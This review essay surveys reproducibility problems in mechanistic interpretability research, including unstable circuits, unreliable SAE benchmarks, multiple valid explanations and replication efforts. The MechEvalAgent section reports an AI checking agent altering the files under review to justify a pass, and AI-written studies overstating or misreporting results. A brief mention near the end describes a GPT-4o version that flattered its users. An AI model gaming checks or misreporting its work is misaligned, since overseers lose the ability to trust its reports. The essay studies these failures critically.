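Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They studied GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks: matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, completing a range of years with a later year, and working out who received something in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each case, they resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search on each new set.

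They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across all models and tasks was 0.56. At that index, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. The index was higher when they generated new prompts of the same kind (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80).

This order is odd because a fresh set of prompts should vary at least as much as a resampled set of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. They did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, so the averages also cover different cases.

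Méloux and colleagues traced the instability to the edge scores. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its average, and with EAP it often exceeded the average. But averaging over 100 prompts cuts this noise to a tenth, so an edge with a large score will nearly always stay in the circuit. The edges that come and go are probably those near the cut-off. They accept that a stable core might exist, since their index counts every edge equally and could miss it.

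The scoring method mattered too. On the year task, they ran seven versions of the search on one of the Llama models. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, and the two circuits shared only three edges, for an index of 0.086. A third circuit had 16 edges, all of them in the 28-edge circuit, but the index for that pair was still only 0.57. A middling index can therefore mean either that each circuit has edges the other lacks or that one circuit contains the other.

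Many of these circuits also worked badly. In the task with John and Mary, the circuits for the same model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Few researchers would publish such a circuit, so published circuits could be more stable.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a circuit repeat the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and give the average Jaccard index and how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and the strength of the alteration. They tested only the EAP family, but they argue that any method that averages scores and then applies a cut-off can turn small fluctuations into different circuits.

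### What it means to remove the rest of the network

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. They usually remove every component outside the circuit and see how much the output changes. But "removing" a component can mean several things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that together define the test:

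| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Whole attention heads, their separate inputs, single neurons or SAE features |
| What to remove | Nodes, edges or longer paths |
| What to put in its place | Zero, an average value, random noise or the value from another prompt |
| Where in the prompt | Every token or only certain tokens |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one |
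| Which set | The circuit or everything else |

The paper compares earlier circuit studies on these choices, and no two match on all of them. If one study reports a faithfulness of 90% and another reports 80%, readers therefore can't tell from those figures which circuit is better. Pruning researchers had a similar problem when they used the same words for different measures.

The score can depend on what replaces the component's activation. Suppose the activation is always close to 10, whatever the prompt. Replacing it with zero may break the model, which makes the component look essential. Replacing it with its average hardly changes the output, which makes the component look irrelevant. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, since the model needs the component even though its activation carries no information about the particular prompt.

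### Do SAEs from different seeds agree?

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different dictionaries. Researchers compare them by looking for each feature's closest partner in the other dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if its closest partner has a cosine similarity above 0.7. This is a loose standard, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. A stricter count also requires the encoder and the decoder to point to the same partner. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features were shared between seeds, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

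The similarity of the closest partner is above zero even for two random dictionaries, because each feature has thousands of candidates. In a layer of 2,304 numbers, the closest of 65,000 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09 to any given direction. In a layer of 100 numbers, the closest of 1,000 has a similarity of about 0.3. An average similarity of 0.35 would be far above chance in the first case and barely above it in the second.

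*PhysSAE* (2026) reports average agreement between seeds of about 0.35 for SAEs trained on physics-informed neural networks, and interprets this as different seeds finding different but equally valid descriptions. The figure could be close to chance if the networks are small. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports much higher agreement, averaging 0.724 over three seeds, for a model that predicts in-hospital deaths. Its random comparison scored 0.034, but that comparison drew candidate partners at random, while the real matching searched for similar ones, so some of the gap comes from the search.

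*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026, also listed with the same abstract as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds, using random dictionaries as the control. With limited compute, reconstruction error could stop improving while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of that for random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when features are active and what they do lagged behind. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' observation that SAEs reach most of their final explained variance before their directions have moved much. Low agreement between seeds may therefore mean only that training stopped too early.

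Separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may still disagree on some features, however long they train. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in another SAE trained separately. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

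They also found that unstable features can reflect something real. Suppose a network uses a flat plane in its activation space to represent some property. One SAE might describe the plane with a pair of directions pointing north and east, and another with a pair pointing north-east and north-west. Both pairs describe the same plane, but no direction in one pair closely matches a direction in the other, since the nearest are 45 degrees apart. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which this happened. Here researchers can trust the plane, but a label for any one direction describes something the SAE learned by chance.

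### An audit of the tests for SAEs

Developers of new SAE designs usually compare them on SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. Chanin examined six of its tests. Two are versions of sparse probing, a third has a language model label the features, and RAVEL tests edits such as making a model place Paris in Japan.

The remaining two involve switching off features. For Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. They then switch off the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), they train a classifier for each of several professions, switch off the features that matter most to one classifier, and check that the others still work.

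Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores is noise in the test. With a standard deviation s estimated from only five runs, the gap between two single runs must exceed 2.78 × s√2, or about 3.93s, to be reliable at the 95% level. The table gives this minimum gap for some of the tests.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Smallest reliable gap |
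|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, success at the intended change | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

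Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between trained SAEs and the Frozen Decoder in single-feature probing. That gap would be too small to trust from one run of each on the 5 datasets, but they averaged three seeds.

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Sparse probing mostly gave higher scores to SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones. TPP's scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with the truth (a rank correlation of −0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 at its usual setting, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, SCR's correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

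The third experiment tracked SAE scores during training on Gemma 2 2B. Scores should rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP scores with 500 features fell. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its usual setting. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either test.

The remaining tests often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The others were RAVEL's overall score and sparse probing on 113 datasets, with one feature and with five. On several measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. If the variants were equally good, this would happen 37.5% of the time by chance (¾ × ½), so the pattern is consistent with a noisy test.

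Chanin helped develop SAEBench, the suite he was auditing, but he also helped develop the artificial benchmark that served as the standard. Real language models may have different kinds of features from those in that benchmark. The two tests that need real language, automatic labels and RAVEL, were not checked against known features.

### Running the code behind the claims

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. The agent answers a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers, and whether the findings hold on new data or another model. Of the 30 studies it checked, people wrote ten. In another ten, an AI agent had tested a published paper's hypothesis with its own experiments, and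 in the last ten, an AI agent had investigated an open question.

Human reviewers answered the same questions and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others that the reviewers missed. Most of the extra problems concerned reproducibility and generalisation, which take people the longest to check. The reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each study. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

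The count of 51 can't serve as a rate for human research because it covers all 30 studies, and an AI agent wrote two-thirds of them. The overall failure rates do set a lower limit for the human studies. More than 90% of the 30 studies, or at least 28, had at least one reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human studies did. These failures could be minor, though. A study could fail because a single block of code crashed or repeated earlier work, and one failure in any of MechEvalAgent's three runs was enough.

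The agent-written studies included false conclusions. One reported that its results "strongly support" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's normal performance, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong answer. In another, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. A third tested its circuit on the first 20 examples without saying so, and reported a correlation of 0.66, where the full dataset gave 0.72. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent sometimes repeated conclusions it remembered from the published papers.

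The examples from human-written work concern missing or broken material. One study of erasing concepts from a language model lacked the code for two of its experiments, and another included a notebook that did not open because of a formatting error. Such faults prevent others from checking a result, but they are not evidence that it is false.

Three of the paper's authors served as the human reviewers, one for each study, and also gave the agent's judgements an average rating above 4.7 out of 5. An outside panel might have rejected some of the 51 problems. In early tests, the agent sometimes changed the files it was checking to justify a pass, so the team had to restrict its access.

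### Anthropic's claims on another model

Bai and colleagues mostly checked studies using each study's own code and models. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's best-known SAE work. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported millions of interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and used them to steer the model. Outsiders can't access Claude's activations, so Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer.

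The basic claims held up. One feature, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. Turning it up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also steered the model as expected.

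Other features did not match their labels. A feature in a late layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and asked the model to finish a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on the exposure setting of a camera. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and the strength that worked varied by feature.

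The coffin feature behaved consistently, since its activity and its effect on the output involved the same letters, but its label, written by a language model, was wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the old labels hid much of what SAE features could do, though they had little success with Llama 3.1 8B.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and give no rate of wrong labels. They reasonably argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use the method for safety. The failures are weaker evidence about Anthropic's original result, because Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features and could have separate features for coffee and coffins where a smaller one has to combine them. The Anthropic team had also acknowledged that not every feature is cleanly interpretable.

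Replications like this are still scattered. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes Second Look Research, an organisation that aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Lan and colleagues also describe two peer-reviewed papers with conflicting conclusions about very small networks that had learned group composition. A group is a set of actions in which doing any two in a row has the same result as doing one action in the set. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same result as one of the 120. The network is given two actions and has to output the single action equivalent to doing both in order.

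In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents actions as matrices (grids of numbers), so that combining two actions means multiplying their matrices. They examined the networks' weights and outputs, removed parts to test the explanation, and concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm. The circuits, and the order in which they developed, varied between networks.

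Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and concluded instead that the networks rely on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group within the group divides its actions. A third paper, whose first author is a different Wu from AxBench's, brought the two accounts into one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

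This dispute was about interpretation, so a rerun could not have settled it. Settling it took a new analysis, even though the networks were tiny and mathematicians understand the task completely. Researchers who disagree about a circuit in a large language model don't have those advantages.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and objections too small for a paper, and revise them at any time. They hope that these discussions will lead to guidelines for checking interpretability work. The platform would make conflicts easier to find, but somebody would still have to do the analysis that resolves them.

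### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a common way to handle these problems. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

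The proposal comes from the same French laboratory as the resampling study of circuits. Its central idea is that an explanation is an estimate, a simplified model that researchers infer from limited data, and should come with a statement of its uncertainty. An explanation can fail in four ways:

- The estimate can vary with the data or the seed.
- Every explanation of the chosen kind can fit badly.
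- Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well.
- The researchers can measure one thing and claim another, as when a probe finds information about tense and they conclude that the network uses it.

More data helps only with the first of these.

To apply the idea, researchers specify three things: the questions that an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then its average over the questions q,

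L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives)

and the best explanation is the one with the smallest error. If several explanations tie, the researchers should report all of them. They should also run a random control.

The year task on Llama is a good test. Each question is what the model answers when researchers remove everything outside the circuit, each possible explanation is a set of edges, and D is 1 if the circuit's answer differs from the full model's and 0 otherwise. L is then the circuit error that Méloux and colleagues reported. It was 0.19 for the 28-edge circuit and 0.20 for the 10-edge circuit, although the two circuits shared only three edges.

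These figures don't support a claim to have found "the" circuit, because the network may have two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough. Researchers could test this, for example, by removing each circuit from the full model in turn and then both together. If the model keeps working until both are gone, each circuit is a real route. If the model fails without one circuit but works without the other, the second is probably unnecessary.

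But it is also possible that neither circuit explains anything. Of the seven circuits for the year task, five had an error of exactly 0.20, though their sizes ranged from 10 to 23 edges. In the task with John and Mary, five circuits of 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. One would expect such uniform errors if the edges made almost no difference and the errors came from what the model does with nearly everything removed. Measuring the errors of 20 randomly chosen circuits of the same size could settle this. If the proposed circuit beat all 20, the p-value would be 1/21, or just under 0.05. If the random circuits also had errors around 0.20, the proposed circuit would not explain the model's behavior.

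The proposal lets researchers choose their own questions, so they could still pick ones that favour a preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and asks only that researchers state the choice openly. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Much interpretability research is exploratory, so it matters whether researchers say which of their results they have tested.

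## How far machine learning's record carries over to interpretability

Interpretability researchers have made several of the mistakes that retests exposed in machine learning, such as comparing new methods with weak baselines and drawing firm conclusions from results that change with the settings. This doesn't mean their field will have the same history. No experiment can settle whether it will, so the evidence is mostly argument, and most of the people arguing have a stake in one field or the other.

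### Four bad habits

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe four bad habits in machine learning papers. They wrote it for a debate at a conference workshop and criticised their own papers as well as other people's. They took most of their other examples from established researchers they admired, to avoid harming students. Their paper is therefore good evidence that strong researchers have these habits, but they don't measure how common the habits are. They also say they are only speculating that the habits were becoming more common.

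| Habit | Example in machine learning | Closest match in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting speculation as explanation | "Internal covariate shift" as the reason why batch normalization works | Stating what a feature does from the texts that activate it |
| Not finding out what caused a gain | New language-model designs that lost to a 1997 design, the LSTM, after equal tuning | High label scores for SAEs, which networks with random weights can also reach |
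| Using mathematics to impress | An unneeded theorem, with a faulty proof, in the paper on the training method Adam | Weak: the formulas are clear, but they don't define a concept |
| Misusing words | "Reading comprehension" for accuracy on particular datasets | "Feature" for both an entry in an SAE and a concept the network uses |

Confusing speculation with explanation is the machine learning problem that matters most for interpretability. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations during training, improves results. Its inventors said it works by reducing internal covariate shift, meaning changes in the distribution of activations as the network trains, but they never specified how to measure those changes. By the time later work suggested that this explanation may be wrong, other papers were repeating it as well known. Batch normalization was useful whether or not the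 explanation was right, but an interpretability paper often has nothing to offer except its explanation, so presenting speculation as explanation does more harm there.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), the preprint of Stander and colleagues' interpretability study of group composition, recommends treating every proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. The parts of a circuit cause one another's activity, but researchers have only observed that this activity correlates with the task on one set of inputs. The SAE feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", so its label stated a reasonable guess as fact.

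Machine learning's problems with mathematics carry over only weakly to interpretability, because researchers state the SAE objective precisely. Errors arise when they draw conclusions that the objective doesn't support. Suppose an SAE represents a concept by one entry with strength 2. Two entries with the same direction and a strength of 1 each would give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, Σ|fⱼ| = 2, so researchers can't tell from the objective whether the network has one concept or two.

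Lipton and Steinhardt also use "interpretability" as an example of a misused word. It has no agreed meaning, so two papers that seem to disagree may be using it in different senses.

### The rush to SAEs

The recent history of SAEs looks a lot like a fashion in machine learning. After Anthropic demonstrated its Golden Gate Bridge feature in May 2024, so many researchers took up SAEs that some newcomers thought no other approach existed. Critics complained that year that nobody had shown SAEs beating strong alternatives on a practical task, but the complaints had little effect. Interest fell quickly after Smith and colleagues published their negative results in March 2025. This account relies on the recollections of people in the field, including critics who worked on rival methods, rather than on a count of papers.

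SAEs are expensive, which makes the results harder to check. Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation used for GPT-3, which was about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A chip that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 175,000 hours to do a fifth of that. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, this would cost $210,000 to $350,000, not including running the language model to collect its activations.

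Few university groups could pay that much to repeat the training with a new seed. They can test the SAEs that a company has released, as AxBench did, or train smaller ones. But a small SAE's failure is weak evidence about a large one, so outsiders depend on whatever evidence about scale the large laboratories choose to publish.

### Does a public score remove bad ideas?

Some interpretability researchers think their field needs more caution than the rest of machine learning because no benchmark measures whether somebody has understood a network. They argue that researchers who build image classifiers can get by with poor statistics because a bad idea will eventually show up as a low score on ImageNet. Researchers who bring the same habits into interpretability would lose that protection.

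Metric learning weakens this argument. Public scores misled that field for years, until Musgrave and colleagues corrected the record using the same datasets and the same kind of score. On ImageNet, the ranking of models held up on new images. A public score therefore doesn't remove bad ideas on its own, but it gives anyone who suspects one a fairly conclusive way to check, which was missing in the dispute over group composition.

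Interpretability has benchmarks, such as AxBench and SAEBench, but it is hard to know whether they measure the right thing. Chanin found that two of SAEBench's tests could rank a worse SAE above a better one. Researchers can build test networks to avoid this problem. However, they can't be sure which algorithm a network learned if they train it in the ordinary way, and a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble the networks they care about.

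In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic argue that a field can turn to quantitative measurement too early. They point out that biologists discovered cells long before they counted white blood cells to study cancer. They object to papers that define a metric, claim that it tracks some property and then measure it with great care, because the weak point is usually the claim that it tracks the property. When they changed how they trained their own SAEs, the summary statistics looked promising, and they discovered that these were misleading only when they looked at the features.

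Some interpretability researchers prefer to rely on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first, the cells would still have been real.

The rule is harder to apply to a neural network, because the pattern may come from the input. Olah and Jermyn note that a saliency map can look highly structured because the photograph is, and they say researchers have to consider every possible source of the structure. SAEs have the same problem. Heap and colleagues got good labels on random networks, probably because the text itself is structured. Following Olah and Jermyn's rule strictly therefore requires a random control.

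People who favour benchmarks reply that they are cheap. AxBench took a few months and a small budget to build. Supporters also say that a shared test helps unknown groups get attention that would otherwise go to groups that are already famous. Each side stands to gain from its own position, since Anthropic's papers get attention without a benchmark and the academics behind AxBench got theirs through one.

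Advocates of benchmarks have the better case on steering. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did not compare steering with simply asking the model to write about the bridge. AxBench compared steering with prompting and found that prompting worked better, which nobody could have learned from the steered text alone.

### Several explanations of one network

A fair retest of two image classifiers usually shows that one is better or that they perform equally well, and a tie does little harm. But when two explanations of a network both pass the tests, researchers still don't know how the network works.

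Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how often this can happen. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can describe XOR as "either one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and a network might compute it either way. Their network had only two layers of three neurons between input and output, so they could try every circuit.

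One study found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, the researchers listed the logical operations its neurons could be performing. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching places in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

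These counts overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. The result with the two algorithms is harder to dismiss. The median number of circuit readings also rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the researchers widened the network's layers from two neurons to five.

Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of rival explanations, up to four tasks. Large language models learn many more tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones has to show why. They tested one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

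*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested a real language model, GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. The work began from the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to file technical documentation on how their high-risk systems work. A circuit would be little use in such a filing if a second analyst would have filed something contradictory.

Mahale registered the plan in advance and searched for circuits with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. Early layers dominated in 48% of the circuits and late layers in 44%. If nₖ of the N circuits give statement k, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits give different statements is

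F = 1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / N(N − 1)

This came to 73%. It was 59% when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure of a circuit's quality, and 27% when the statement gave only the layers and the circuits were the same size.

The random seed determined the prompts, but comparing only analyses with the same seed made almost no difference to F. An analyst who reran one analysis with new seeds could therefore get much the same statement every time and never notice that other reasonable analyses disagreed with it.

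The circuits were still better than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the full statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale also chose the categories in the statements, though the figure stayed between 70% and 77% under other ways of grouping the circuits by size.

Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, and Bell and Kampman had recommended it to machine learning researchers in 2021. They also write that many psychological theories explain a phenomenon without making predictions precise enough to fail, so conflicting theories persist. Interpretability's claims about mechanisms have the same problem, and psychology may be a closer comparison for them than a field with leaderboards.

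A network's behavior may also have more than one right explanation. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation could be good enough if it predicts or controls what the network does. That standard would satisfy someone who wants to steer a model, but it wouldn't help a regulator who receives one filing that points to early layers and another that points to late layers.

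Stricter questions can sometimes narrow the choice between rival accounts. In Stander and colleagues' account of group composition, each neuron adds two numbers, one for each action, and they nearly cancel for certain pairs of actions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), the paper that reconciled this account with its rival, points out that many sets of weights would have that property and that some of them would make a network perform badly. The account also left out the bias, a constant that each neuron adds. Researchers could see what was missing by asking why the network performs well, and not only what its neurons have in common.

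### Do interpretability researchers criticise themselves more?

Some people in interpretability think their field worries about its methods more than other areas of AI do, and there are good examples of this. The team behind Gemma Scope published evidence against SAEs, and Chanin audited tests he had helped develop. By contrast, nobody declared a crisis in research on small reasoning models after Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest.

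Reviews of ordinary papers are less favorable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, finds that many methods lack an adequate comparison with simple alternatives such as random activations or single neurons, and that researchers often fail to report how reproducible their results are. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, by judgment rather than measurement, on whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce them and whether they predict anything new. None meets all three standards. Probing meets the reproducibility standard and SAEs do not, while methods that read explanations from a model's attention meet none of the three.

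Lan and colleagues, who want the field to develop auditing standards, suggest that both pictures could be accurate because leading groups check their own work carefully, while the wider community has no such assurance. Public concern about methods also doesn't improve the average paper, as the response to earlier warnings in reinforcement learning showed. Machine learning has had many critics of its own, including Lipton and Steinhardt. A proper comparison of the fields would require counting the same faults in similar samples of papers from each.

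Lan and colleagues think that the field was right to begin without rules and now has enough experience to start writing some. One of their models for these rules is a biology standard listing the minimum a scientist must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. They want the rules to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The careless answers on machine learning's checklists support that warning.

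### Cases chosen because they failed

Machine learning's whole record of retests has the same bias as audits, because researchers mostly check work they already suspect. Suppose a field has 100 lines of research and progress is illusory in 20 of them. Researchers who are good at spotting problems pick ten to retest, and eight of these are among the 20. The failure rate among the retests is then 80%, four times the true rate. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for machine learning.

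Selection can also hide problems. Retesters usually need working code and data, so the least careful work may escape retesting. Recht and colleagues looked for damage on ImageNet and found very little, but reassuring results like this are less likely to become famous.

The choice of machine learning as the reference class has a similar selection problem. SAEs received most of the scrutiny in interpretability because so many people used them, and their troubles prompted comparisons with metric learning and recommender systems. People who look for precedents for a failure will usually find some. If they had started from an interpretability result that held up, such as the finding that a network adds numbers using a Fourier transform, they might have chosen other precedents.

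### Forecasts for a method, a subfield and the whole enterprise

Machine learning's record is most useful for forecasting what will happen to a single new method. If only the developers of an interpretability method have tested it, its reported lead will probably shrink when outsiders tune the alternatives and add a random control. This happened to 11 of the 12 neural recommenders retested by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, who had not picked the worst papers. The results for SAEs in steering and in detecting harmful requests fit this pattern. A lead that shrinks can still be real, as CosFace's was on pictures of cars.

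Forecasts for a subfield are much less certain. In neural search, Lin withdrew his criticism in the same year as the audit it had prompted. Reinforcement learning changed even more. Potts, a Stanford researcher who advised two of AxBench's developers, recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that it went from deeply unfashionable to the most popular topic in AI in 2022. He concludes that judging claims one at a time is wiser than dismissing whole areas. The negative results on SAEs are therefore good evidence of what SAEs did in those tests, but a poor guide to what researchers will be doing with similar methods in five years.

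Machine learning's record of failed retests gives little reason for pessimism about interpretability as a whole, because machine learning advanced rapidly while many of its lines of research stalled. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for those tests may not have been worth it. But they deny that loose standards caused the field's success, and point to the careful studies that taught researchers how to train deep networks.

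Interpretability may not share that resilience. The 2012 network clearly recognised images better than its rivals, even if its creators misunderstood some of the reasons. A field without such results can be wrong for longer. Lipton and Steinhardt mention N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that attracted a whole community of researchers after the discovery of X-rays and proved not to exist. Potts lists fields that people once thought irrelevant, including neural networks and, before modern encryption, number theory. His list includes only fields that succeeded, and N-rays are a single failure, so these examples can't show how often doubted fields succeed or fail.

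The practical results so far are better evidence. Potts credits interpretability with several improvements to AI models, starting in 2013, when researchers used a new way of analysing a network to find a better ImageNet classifier. He counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes such successes easier to find. He is much less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety, although he wrote the essay for a meeting organised by two companies that work on interpretability and calls it one of his favourite areas of research. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not analyse its internals. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in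 the near term and invest in interpretability for later.
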